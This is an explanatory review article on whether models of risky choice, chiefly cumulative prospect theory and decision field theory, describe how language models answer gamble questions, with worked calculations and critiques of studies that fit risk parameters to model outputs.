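# Whether Models of Risky Choice Describe How Language Models Gamble

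## Gambles, risk attitudes and language-model answers

In the study of decision making, a gamble is an option that pays stated amounts of money with probabilities that are stated or can be learned. Psychologists and economists have long used gambles to measure how people respond to risk. Since about 2022, researchers have also presented gambles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They fit a theory of human choice to the answers and report the fitted numbers as the model's attitude to risk.

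One such question offers a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, with nothing otherwise. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, put it to GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and obtained a probability of 0.28 for the risky option. People lean the same way at much smaller stakes, though less strongly. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, 44% of participants preferred an 80% chance of £4 to a sure £3. GPT-3's 0.28 could reflect an aversion to risk, familiarity with a famous problem, or nothing stable. Deciding between these depends on how GPT-3 answers other questions and on what "aversion to risk" means.

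### Expected value, utility and risk attitude

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $3,200, which is $200 more than the sure amount. Someone who cared only about average winnings would always take the gamble.

Expected utility theory instead averages utility, which is what the money is worth to the chooser. Suppose utility equals the square root of the amount. Then $3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and $4,000 a utility of 63.2, so an 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. The sure $3,000 now has the higher expected utility, because the fourth thousand adds less utility than each of the first three.

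A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the chooser values as much as the gamble. For the square-root chooser it is $2,560, the sum whose square root is 50.6. Risk attitude is the tendency to prefer safer or riskier options beyond what their expected values justify, and the certainty equivalent is one way to measure it. The gamble's expected value is $3,200, so a certainty equivalent of $2,560 means the chooser is risk-averse. A certainty equivalent of $3,200 would mean the chooser is risk-neutral, and a higher one would mean risk seeking. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* includes a choice between a 50% chance of 1,000 shekels and 450 shekels for sure. Someone who takes the 450 is also risk-averse, because they give up 50 shekels of expected value for certainty.

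A single choice only puts a limit on the certainty equivalent. Someone who takes the $3,000 values the gamble at less than $3,000, but that value could be $2,990 or $29. If utility is money raised to some power, every exponent below about 0.78 produces the same choice. Someone who values dollars one for one, but treats an 80% chance as if it were less than 75%, also takes the $3,000. Most of the work on language models fits cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which allows for both curved utility and distorted probabilities and adds extra weight on losses, so a researcher needs many different gambles to tell these effects apart.

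### How a language model produces a choice

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Binz and Schulz labelled the two options F and J and ended their question with "A: Option", so that the next token would be one of the letters. The figure of 0.28 is the probability of F. In ordinary use, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats.

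Whoever runs the model can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities of 0.28 and 0.72 stay as they are. At T = 0.5 they become 0.13 and 0.87, and at T = 0 the more likely letter appears every time. The sure $3,000 would therefore come up in about 72, 87 or 100 runs out of 100, depending on the temperature, even though the model itself is the same.

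Asking a model the same question repeatedly yields a choice proportion, the share of independent answers that pick a given option. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, for example, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked each model each question ten times at temperature 1. How decided or hesitant a model looks in such data depends partly on the temperature.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they state a choice, and the choice then depends on that reasoning, which is also sampled. If the reasoning arrives at $3,200 against $3,000 and concludes that the larger figure is better, the final letter is close to certain. Chance entered earlier, when the model sampled its reasoning. Ge and colleagues found that even asking for a one-sentence explanation can change the answers, more so in models trained mainly for conversation than in those trained to work through problems. A measured risk attitude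 therefore describes a model under a particular prompt and setting, and it may not hold under others.

### Fitting, predicting and explaining

A report that a language model "is risk-averse, with a curvature of 0.7" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that a researcher can fit a theory of risky choice to the model's answers. A stronger claim is that the fitted theory predicts the model's answers to new gambles. The strongest is that the theory describes the process that produced the answers. Researchers easily move from the weakest claim to the strongest, partly because words like "aversion", "attitude" and "preference" already sound like descriptions of a process.

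Readers can learn almost nothing from a successful fit alone. Fitting a theory means searching a range of parameter values for the set whose predictions are closest to the data, and the search always produces numbers because at least one set is always closest. Theories of variable choice usually contain a sensitivity parameter, β, which sets how sharply choice proportions respond to a difference in value. At β = 0, the theory predicts a 50–50 split for any pair of gambles, whatever the values of curvature and loss aversion. If a program answers every question by flipping a coin, a good fit puts β near zero, and the software reports whichever values of curvature and loss aversion it stopped at. With few repetitions, chance streaks will also look like preferences.

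Ge and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small conversational model, lists of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. The value-function exponent fitted to its choices was 48, where 1 is risk-neutral. Read as a risk attitude, this would mean an absurdly large appetite for risk. But the fitted sensitivity for gains was 0.01, the lowest value the procedure allowed, so under the fitted model the choices between gains were close to random. Ge and colleagues call their fitted model a descriptive summary and advise caution in interpreting individual parameters.

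Prediction is a harder test, and relatives of the opening gamble show how it works. Divide both chances of winning by four, so that the choice lies between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. Under expected utility theory the preference must keep its direction, since both sides shrink by the same factor. GPT-3 passed: Binz and Schulz obtained a probability of 0.22 for the $4,000 option. (People often fail here. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice*, the share picking the riskier option rose from 44% to 58% after the same change.)

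Binz and Schulz also placed the original choice inside a two-stage game. The game has a 75% chance of ending at once with no payout and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers either an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. The player has to choose between these before the first stage. Multiplying the probabilities again gives a 20% chance of $4,000 against a 25% chance of $3,000. GPT-3 chose the risky option with probability 0.67. That probability would have been 0.22, as in the plain version of this gamble, if GPT-3 had multiplied the stages together, and 0.28, as in the original choice, if it had ignored the first stage. No curvature of the utility function gives all three answers. GPT-3 would seem risk-averse to a researcher who used only the plain gambles and risk-seeking to one who used only the two-stage game.

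Even if a theory passed such tests, we still wouldn't know what process produced the choices, because very different procedures can lead to the same choices. The square-root chooser takes the sure $3,000, and so does a chooser that compares the worst outcome of each option without multiplying anything. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* uses 47 candidate reasons for picking one gamble over another, some as simple as comparing worst outcomes.

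A language model may also be recalling answers from its training data. The opening gamble comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, the forerunner of CPT, and textbooks have reprinted it ever since. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a published reply to Binz and Schulz, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) discuss Binz and Schulz's admission that human-like answers might come from human-written training data as well as from similar cognitive processes. Choices on famous gambles cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing a model on new gambles can at least rule out word-for-word recall.

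### The early studies, 2022 to 2024

Later work still relies on the methods of the first studies, although the models they tested are long out of date. In the journal version of the GPT-3 study, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated the model as a participant in psychological experiments. They gave it more than 13,000 gamble problems from an existing collection. Only the largest of four GPT-3 versions beat chance, and it did somewhat worse than people. They then tested for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified, comparing the answers to two selected problems for each bias, and found three. GPT-3 favoured guaranteed outcomes, gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities, and changed its preference when the same outcomes appeared as losses instead of gains. They did not fit risk parameters in this analysis, and finding three of the six biases is weak support for calling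 the model a prospect-theory chooser.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were consistent enough to reflect a stable preference, a check that should come before fitting any model of risky choice. In the risk tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo divided 100 points between two risky assets 25 times per run, at prices that changed from task to task. Choices contradict each other if, for instance, the model buys bundle X when it could have afforded Y, and elsewhere buys Y when X would have cost less. The model made no contradictory choices in 95 of 100 runs. This result is informative because 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed the same test. On a consistency score from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.998 and a human comparison group averaged 0.980.

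Small changes in format undid much of this. When Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average score for risk fell to 0.901, and when they offered a menu of 11 ready-made splits, it fell to 0.843. They estimated a utility exponent for the original format (0.49 for the model, 0.34 for people) but not for the other two, because they could no longer say that the choices fitted any well-behaved utility function. This is good practice, and following it would have made much of the later work easier to interpret.

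Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, note that several studies had already used prospect theory's value function to measure risk aversion in language models. Their framework estimates the function's curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion together. They borrowed a design that economists had used with villagers in Vietnam, based on tables called price lists. Each row offers a choice between a safer option A and a riskier option B, and B becomes more attractive row by row. In the first list, A pays $20 with a 30% chance and $5 otherwise. B pays $2 with a 90% chance and otherwise a prize that rises from $34 to $850 over 14 rows. Someone choosing by expected value would switch from A to B at row 8, where the prize reaches $92. The row where a chooser actually switches, combined with the answer to a second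 list of gains, gives ranges for curvature and probability weighting. A third list, with losses, does the same for loss aversion.

Jia and colleagues ran the lists 300 times on each of three commercial models and treated each run as a separate human subject. In the averages below, a curvature of 1 means risk neutrality and a lower value means risk aversion. A weighting below 1 means that small probabilities get too much weight, and a loss aversion above 1 means that a loss outweighs an equal gain.

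| | Curvature (α) | Probability weighting (γ) | Loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Human sample | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

Jia and colleagues concluded that the language models are broadly human-like, averse to risk and to losses, but differ greatly from one another. The estimates were not very stable, however. When the prompt first described an imaginary person with random traits such as age, sex and education, ChatGPT's curvature parameter rose from 0.40 to 0.74. Its probability-weighting parameter fell from 1.18 to 0.85, which means it went from underweighting small probabilities to overweighting them.

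The reply format is a more basic problem. For each of the two lists of gains, the prompt asked for a single row number from 1 to 13, the last row at which the model would take A, and forbade any explanation. A model could not switch back and forth between the options, as a confused or random chooser would, and any permitted number yielded parameters. A program that ignored the lists and replied 7, the middle of the range, both times would fit a curvature of 0.62 and a weighting of 0.72 under the framework's equations. It would count as risk-averse and as overweighting small probabilities, and on these two parameters taken together it would be closer to the human averages than any of the three models was. Human-like values from these lists are therefore poor evidence that a model weighed the gambles at all. The consistency test of Chen and colleagues could not have caught this problem within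 a list, because a single switching row always implies a consistent set of choices.

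## Predicting choices with cumulative prospect theory

Jia and colleagues estimated curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting, which are the parameters of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky published the theory in 1979 to explain choices that expected utility theory cannot. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into cumulative prospect theory (CPT).

CPT assigns each option a numerical value and predicts that people will take the option with the higher value. For example, pair 1 offers $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing. Pair 2 offers $30 for sure or a gamble that pays $36 or $28 with equal chances. Both gambles pay $32 on average, but with typical human parameters, CPT predicts that people will take the sure $30 in pair 1 and the gamble in pair 2.

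### Gains and losses

In expected utility theory as economists usually apply it, people value their total wealth. In prospect theory they value changes from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. Researchers who use gambles normally set the reference point at zero, so that any money won is a gain and any money paid is a loss. The value of an amount x is then

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

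v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The exponent α is the curvature. Below 1, it produces risk aversion for gains, as with the square-root chooser, but the opposite for losses: losing $60 is less than twice as bad as losing $30, so an even chance of losing $60 or nothing looks better than a sure loss of $30. The multiplier λ is loss aversion. At λ = 2.25, losing $30 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $30 pleases. (Tversky and Kahneman allowed losses an exponent of their own, but their estimates for the two came out the same.)

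With α = 0.88, the $30 in our pairs has a value of 19.95, and the $40 has a value of 25.69. The larger prize is 33% more money but has only 29% more value. This difference isn't enough to make anyone take the sure $30 in pair 1, because 80% of 25.69 is 20.55, still more than 19.95. The preference for the sure amount has to come from how people treat the 80% chance.

### Distorted probabilities

In CPT a stated probability p enters the calculation as w(p), where

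w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the formula returns p unchanged. At γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and an 80% chance as 61%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people notice changes in probability most near impossibility and certainty. Going from 90% to 100% adds 0.29 to w, compared with 0.06 for going from 60% to 70%.

The gamble in pair 1 is now worth 0.607 × 25.69, or about 15.6, well below the sure $30, which is worth 19.95. The gamble's certainty equivalent is $22.70.

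Weighting also explains why, as described earlier, more people take the risky option once both chances of winning are divided by four. Under these parameters, $4,000 has 1.29 times the value of $3,000. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.607, so an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.29 = 0.78 times as much as a sure $3,000, and the theory predicts that people will choose the sure amount. When the chances fall to 20% for $4,000 and 25% for $3,000, their weights are 0.261 and 0.291. The $4,000 gamble is then worth more, because 0.261 × 1.29 = 0.34 is greater than 0.291. GPT-3 leaned towards the safer option in both choices, so its answers did not show the distortion that these human parameters imply.

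### Why the weights became cumulative

Pair 2 raises a problem because both payoffs are gains and each has a 50% chance. If each received a weight of 0.42, the weights would add up to only 0.84 and the gamble would have a value below 18. By the same arithmetic, an even chance of $30 or $31 would be worth less than $30 for sure, even though it never pays less than $30. The 1979 theory avoided this problem for gambles with two gains and no chance of winning nothing by treating the smaller gain as certain and applying the probability weight only to the difference between the two.

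The problem remained for gambles that could also pay nothing. Compare a 2% chance of $100 with a gamble that has a 1% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $90. The first option dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. But a 1% chance counts as 5.5% and a 2% chance as only 8.1%, so weighting each payoff separately gives the worse gamble a value of about 6.1 and the better one 4.7. Kahneman and Tversky had assumed that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating anything, but some critics objected.

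The solution, which the economist John Quiggin had proposed in 1982, is to distort cumulative probabilities instead of separate ones. Rank the gains from best to worst. The weight of each gain x is

π(x) = w(chance of x or better) − w(chance of better than x)

and the value of the gamble is the sum of π(x) × v(x) over its payoffs. For losses, the ranking starts from the worst loss, with a separate γ. In the example, the $100 keeps its weight of 0.055 and the $90 gets 0.081 − 0.055 = 0.026. The worse gamble is now worth 4.5, just below the better one, as it should be. Tversky and Kahneman proved that CPT follows from a short list of conditions on preferences, and obeying dominance is one of its consequences.

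In pair 2, the better payoff, $36, gets a weight of w(0.5) = 0.421, and the $28 gets the remaining 0.579, although the two are equally likely. The gamble's value is 0.421 × 23.42 + 0.579 × 18.77 = 20.73, slightly more than the 19.95 of the sure $30. Its certainty equivalent is $31.34. The distortion is as strong as in pair 1, but it lowers the gamble's value less because the two payoffs are only $8 apart.

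Papers on language models that cite the 1992 article do not always use its weights. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives the 1992 value and weighting functions but weights each payoff separately and adds the results, even for gambles with two gains. This rule agrees with CPT at the paper's estimated γ of 1.00 for gains, but at a human-like 0.61 it would reverse CPT's prediction for pair 2. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a formula that matches CPT's for gambles with two gains. The γ reported for the same model can therefore have different meanings in different papers.

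### The usual human estimates

The parameters above come from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three sessions, Tversky and Kahneman showed them 56 gambles with two outcomes, half with gains and half with losses. The students compared each gamble with a list of seven sure amounts, then with a finer list around the point where they had switched between the gamble and the sure amount. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the two sure amounts on either side of the switch in the finer list. The median fitted values were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ in gains and 0.69 for γ in losses.

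The main result was a pattern across four kinds of gamble. These are the median certainty equivalents:

| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk-seeking |

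Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four attitudes. When Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to change a model's risk attitude in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, they chose one test question for each of the four cases.

The fitted parameters predict this pattern better than they predict the amounts. With these parameters, the formulas give a certainty equivalent of $10 for the 5% chance of winning $100, while the students' median was $14. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum only if the prize was at least $202. The formulas put this minimum at $274, because the weights and the curvature add to the effect of λ.

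The procedure also made the students look more consistent than they were. The computer rejected any answer that contradicted an earlier one in the same list, and the student had to answer again. Even so, the correlation between a student's certainty equivalents for the same gamble in different sessions averaged only 0.55.

Estimates from other human samples differ. Wang and colleagues compare language models with values of 0.67 for curvature, 2.63 for loss aversion and 0.685 for probability weighting, from a 2010 study by Tanaka and colleagues. Jia and colleagues used a human sample with a curvature of 0.52. Judged by curvature alone, a language model with α = 0.7 would therefore be more risk-averse than people by one benchmark and less so by another. Loss aversion is the least reliable benchmark. The review *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* notes that evidence has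 accumulated against treating it as a fundamental regularity, and that theories differ on whether it is a stable trait or a response to circumstances.

### From values to choice proportions

Nothing in CPT so far is random. Someone with these parameters would take the sure $30 every time in pair 1 and the gamble every time in pair 2, even though the gamble in pair 2 is ahead by only 0.78. Real people are less consistent. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 142 people who chose between the two gambles in each of 91 pairs, then faced the same pairs again about two weeks later. On average they changed 29% of their choices. The group's choices as a whole hardly changed, and the majority choice switched in only four pairs.

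To predict choice proportions, researchers add a second rule that turns a difference in value into a probability. The most common is the logistic rule:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V(gamble) − V(sure))))

Here β is the sensitivity described earlier. As it grows, the option with the higher value wins almost every time. Here is the whole calculation for β = 0.5, with each figure computed before rounding:

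| Step | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sure $30 | 19.95 | 19.95 |
| Value of the gamble | 15.61 | 20.73 |
| Difference | −4.34 | 0.78 |
| Difference × β | −2.17 | 0.39 |
| Predicted choice proportion for the gamble | 10% | 60% |

If two answers to the same question are independent, they will differ 18% of the time in pair 1 and 48% in pair 2.

All of this variability comes from the logistic rule. CPT supplies the two values and contributes nothing to the spread around them. A different rule would turn the same values into different proportions. Suppose a chooser always identifies the better option but picks the other one by mistake in 10% of cases. The gamble's share would still be 10% in pair 1, but in pair 2 it would be 90%. As Kovalenko and colleagues point out, researchers have found that different rules for randomness can lead to opposite predictions from the same underlying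 theory. A study that rejects "CPT" has really rejected CPT together with one such rule. (Decision field theory takes another route and derives the variability from the comparison process itself.)

The logistic rule can make implausible predictions when two options are close in value. With the parameters used here, it predicts that people offered a choice between $31 for sure and $30 for sure will take the $30 in 43% of cases, though nobody would choose the smaller amount. The rule uses only the difference in value, so it treats an obvious comparison as if it were as hard as a subtle one with the same difference.

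β also depends on the units. Writing the payoffs in cents multiplies every value by about 58, and a β of 0.5 would then make the choice in pair 1 all but certain. Wang and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which amounts to fixing it at 1. In our pairs this would change the predictions from 10% and 60% to 1% and 69%. When β cannot adjust, the other parameters have to absorb however random or decided a model's answers are, and a low α may then partly reflect noise.

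### Answers that CPT cannot produce

CPT's formulas don't include the order of the options. If a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of what it is, then in pair 2 it will choose the gamble 80% of the time when the gamble is listed first and 20% when it is listed second. CPT with the logistic rule predicts the same probability for both orders. A researcher who always lists the sure amount first won't detect the model's preference for the first option, and may report it as risk aversion.

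Choice proportions contradict the theory if they differ between wordings of the same gamble, such as "an 80% chance" and "a 4 in 5 chance", or "you win $40" and "you receive $40". But a change of wording can also move the reference point. Suppose someone first receives $40 and then chooses between losing $10 for sure and a 20% chance of losing all $40. The final amounts are the same as in pair 1. If the chooser now counts from $40, both options are losses. The sure loss has a value of −17.1 and the gamble −14.9 (with λ = 2.25 and the γ of 0.69 for losses), and the predicted share for the gamble rises from 10% to 75%.

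CPT can therefore explain a large effect of wording, but only if the wording moved the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they have no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so a researcher can make the theory fit almost any result by deciding, after seeing the data, that the reference point must have shifted. For example, CPT's formulas predict the same choice proportion for the two-stage game that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3 as for the plain version, but GPT-3's answers to the two differed widely. Explaining that difference with CPT requires separate evidence that GPT-3 framed the game differently.

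The remaining restrictions arise because each option's value doesn't depend on the options it appears with. Majority choices cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A dominated option also cannot win more than half of the time, although the logistic rule allows it to win fairly often. Tversky and Kahneman accepted this limit on dominated options as a drawback, since people do sometimes choose such options when the dominance is hard to see, and the 1979 version of the theory could explain why.

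### Does CPT describe people?

A language model that violates CPT may still choose as people do, because researchers dispute how well the theory describes human choices. The sharpest criticism concerns the cumulative weights. In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) measured how the relative weights of payoffs change when their ranking changes.

CPT predicts that such changes can be large. Suppose a gamble has a 40% chance of its best payoff and a 30% chance of each of the other two. At γ = 0.61, the middle payoff has 0.35 times the weight of the worst. If the best payoff is lowered until it falls between the other two, the former middle payoff becomes the best. Its weight relative to the worst rises to 0.68, although its amount and probability are the same. In Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments, the estimated changes were between −3% and +3%. Without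 rank dependence, CPT would have the same problem with dominance as the 1979 version of prospect theory.

Earlier experiments had also tested rank dependence, but the appendix to the published version, *Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), argues that their results are hard to interpret without a specific model of noisy choice. As with the logistic rule, a choice proportion that moves from 60% to 55% may reflect different weights or only a less sensitive chooser. The dispute over rank dependence matters little for gambles with two gains, like pair 2, where the 1979 and 1992 rules give the same value, but it matters once a study uses three or more payoffs.

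Another objection is that CPT describes only some people. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people choices designed to separate probability weighting from the influence of the other option on offer, which CPT excludes, and found that both played a role. When they sorted participants into three types, only 38% made choices that followed mainly from prospect theory. An average human parameter may therefore describe a mixture of people who choose in different ways. A set of answers from a language model may also be a mixture, because the model may reason differently from one run to the next.

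Simpler and more complicated models can also match CPT's fit. Kovalenko and colleagues cite work in which expected utility theory with random errors explained the data at least as well as CPT. In their own analysis, adding a term for aversion to large losses improved on CPT with the logistic rule, though only slightly on average.

The most recent debate is about whether the fourfold pattern and loss aversion reflect attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024) asked people to value gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless versions that paid 10% of $25 for certain. People showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion for both. Because the second kind involves no risk, Oprea concluded that the pattern reflects mistakes in handling complicated options rather than an attitude to risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* re-analyses the data and defends the older interpretation.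 It attributes the similarity between the two sets of valuations to the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions, and who chose dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies.

Some of the criticism is compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's own position. They offered CPT as a description of choices, not as a standard of rationality, so showing that the choices are mistakes would not by itself refute it. They also expected the cumulative weights to be inaccurate in detail and thought that people facing a complex problem often use shortcuts that no such formula captures.

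## Predicting variable choices with decision field theory

CPT with the logistic rule gives every gamble a fixed value and then adds randomness to the choice. Decision field theory (DFT), which Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) applied to choices under uncertainty, attributes this randomness to shifts in attention. In DFT, a person considers a gamble's possible outcomes in turn. Each thought makes one option look better, these comparisons add up, and the person chooses once the total is large enough. Attention shifts differently each time, so the same person can answer the same question differently.

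Under decision field theory, choices become less predictable when the payoffs are more spread out. Someone who does not dislike risk can therefore look risk-averse to a researcher who fits CPT.

### How a preference builds up

Pair 1 in the previous section offered $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $40. At any moment, the chooser thinks either about winning the gamble, which would pay $10 more than the sure amount, or about losing it, which would pay $30 less. More likely outcomes get more attention. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and González-Vallejo (2009), in *Cognitive Models of Choice*, simplify the theory by assuming that every dollar counts the same and that average attention matches the stated probabilities, so the chooser thinks about winning 80% of the time.

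The running preference R then changes from one moment to the next:

R(t + 1) = m × R(t) + D(t + 1)

D is the momentary difference, here either +10 or −30. The memory factor m sets how much of the earlier preference is kept. At m = 1 all of it is kept, and below 1 the early comparisons gradually lose their influence. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) gives a general version for any number of options. The examples below use m = 1 and start R at zero.

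The process stops when R reaches a threshold in either direction. Suppose the threshold in pair 1 is $32. Four thoughts of winning in a row raise R to 10, 20, 30 and then 40, and the chooser takes the gamble. If the chooser instead starts with two thoughts of losing, they lower R to −30 and then −60, and the chooser takes the sure $30. Most sequences mix the two kinds of thought and take longer.

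A higher threshold represents more caution. With a low threshold, people decide quickly, and a few chance thoughts can determine the choice. In one of Busemeyer and Diederich's calculations, raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increased the probability of choosing the better option from 58% to 69%, but the decision took six times as long.

Time pressure can even reverse a preference if attention starts with one feature and moves to another later. Someone choosing health insurance might consider cost first, then quality, and so choose the cheaper plan when rushed but the higher-quality plan when given more time. The logistic rule can't produce such a reversal, because changing β moves a choice proportion closer to 50% or further away, but never across it.

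### From comparisons to choice proportions

In the simplest case, the choice proportion depends on three quantities:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (d/s) × k))

Here d is the mean of the momentary difference, s is its standard deviation, and k is the threshold divided by s. In *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, Busemeyer and Townsend (1992) derived a more general solution that allows for fading memory and an initial leaning towards one option. Without either, it reduces to this formula, which Scheibehenne and colleagues also use.

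Pair 2 offered $30 for sure or a gamble that pays $36 or $28 with equal chances. The gamble is therefore either $6 better or $2 worse than the sure amount. With k = 2, the calculation for both pairs is:

| Step | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary differences | +$10 (80%), −$30 (20%) | +$6 (50%), −$2 (50%) |
| Mean, d | $2 | $2 |
| Standard deviation, s | $16 | $4 |
| d/s | 0.125 | 0.5 |
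| 2 × (d/s) × k | 0.5 | 2 |
| Predicted choice proportion for the gamble | 62% | 88% |

Both gambles are worth $2 more on average than the sure amount, so a logistic rule applied to expected value would predict the same proportion of gamble choices for both pairs at any given sensitivity (73% at β = 0.5). DFT predicts different proportions because the $2 advantage is harder to detect when the comparisons vary between +10 and −30.

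The theory also predicts how often people will change their answer when asked the same question twice. If the two answers are independent, they would differ 47% of the time in pair 1 and 21% in pair 2. Kovalenko and colleagues report that people typically reverse 20–30% of their choices when asked again, and close to 50% in some tasks. DFT can explain why the rate differs between tasks, whereas the logistic rule on its own would need a different β for each task.

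One limitation of the formula is that it assumes each comparison moves the preference only slightly. If the preference moved in jumps as large as those in the table, the exact proportions would be 69% and 92%.

Using k = 2 for both pairs makes the threshold $32 in pair 1 but only $8 in pair 2. Scheibehenne and colleagues explicitly assume that people set the threshold in proportion to s. If the threshold were fixed at $32, the formula would predict that nearly everyone takes the gamble in pair 2. One advantage of the proportional threshold over the logistic rule is that writing the payoffs in cents doesn't change the predictions, because it multiplies d and s by the same factor.

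Allowing for an initial leaning helps describe language models, which may favour whichever option comes first. Suppose being listed first gives an option a head start of a quarter of the threshold. By Busemeyer and Townsend's general solution, in pair 1 a model would then choose the gamble 74% of the time when it is listed first and 49% when it is listed second. In pair 2 the figures would be 94% and 79%, so the head start has a larger effect in pair 1, where the choice is harder.

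### Why the other option matters

CPT values each option separately, but in DFT the predictability of a choice depends on how the two options' payoffs vary together. Suppose one gamble pays $40 on heads and $10 on tails, and another pays $39 on heads and $9 on tails. If the same coin flip decides both, the first gamble always pays $1 more, so DFT predicts that everyone will choose it.

If each gamble has its own coin, the chooser may compare $40 with $9, or $10 with $39. The mean difference is still $1, but its standard deviation rises from zero to about $21, and the predicted share of choices for the better gamble falls to 55%. CPT gives each gamble the same value in both cases, so it predicts no change.

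The same mechanism allows some patterns of choice that a logistic rule rules out. For pairwise choices among a sure $34, a sure $33 and an 80% chance of $40, DFT with k = 2 predicts that people will always choose $34 over $33, choose $33 over the gamble 56% of the time, and choose $34 over the gamble 62% of the time. Under the logistic rule, the last figure would have to be at least as high as each of the other two. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity, and Busemeyer and Diederich cite experiments in which people systematically violated it. They acknowledge that DFT can't explain occasional reports of majority choices that form a cycle, which CPT can't explain either.

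DFT treats pricing as a different process from choosing. Busemeyer and Townsend describe a person who compares a price with the gamble, then adjusts the price up or down until a comparison ends in indifference. The final price depends partly on the first price tried and on the size of the adjustments. A person might therefore price one gamble higher but choose the other, which researchers call a preference reversal.

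There is some evidence that people choose as DFT predicts. Scheibehenne and colleagues compared DFT with a model in which people add up proportional differences between payoffs, so that $10 against $5 counts as much as $100 against $50. Participants chose repeatedly between randomly generated gambles, and both models fitted the data equally well. The researchers then used the fitted parameters to construct new pairs of gambles for which the models' predictions differed as much as possible. Choices on those pairs were much closer to DFT's predictions.

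This experiment didn't test DFT against CPT. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020) describe an extended version of DFT as one of two possible replacements for CPT, which a growing number of choice paradoxes contradict. They note that no earlier study had directly compared the three models.

### How curvature can imitate the effect of spread

Suppose a language model chose according to the simple version of DFT, with proportions of 62% in pair 1 and 88% in pair 2. A researcher who doesn't know this fits CPT with the logistic rule and no probability weighting (γ = 1). A curvature of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 2.3 reproduce both proportions to the nearest percentage point. The researcher would report moderate risk aversion, even though the language model valued every dollar equally.

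Curvature can imitate DFT here because it lowers the value of the 80% chance of $40, the wide gamble, more than that of the narrow $36-or-$28 gamble. But the imitation breaks down when the sure amount becomes the better option on average. These are the predicted choice proportions for each gamble against $30 and against $34:

| | Wide, against $30 | Narrow, against $30 | Wide, against $34 | Narrow, against $34 |
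|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT, k = 2 | 62% | 88% | 38% | 12% |
| CPT, α = 0.82, β = 2.3 | 62% | 88% | 3% | 11% |

In DFT, greater spread moves the proportion of choices for the wide gamble towards 50%, so that gamble is chosen less often when it is the better option and more often when it is the worse one. Curvature makes the wide gamble less attractive in both cases.

Changing the CPT parameters would not remove the disagreement. DFT predicts that each gamble will be chosen over a sure $32 half the time. Under CPT with the logistic rule, this means that both gambles have the same value as $32, so they should be chosen equally often over $30 or any other sure amount.

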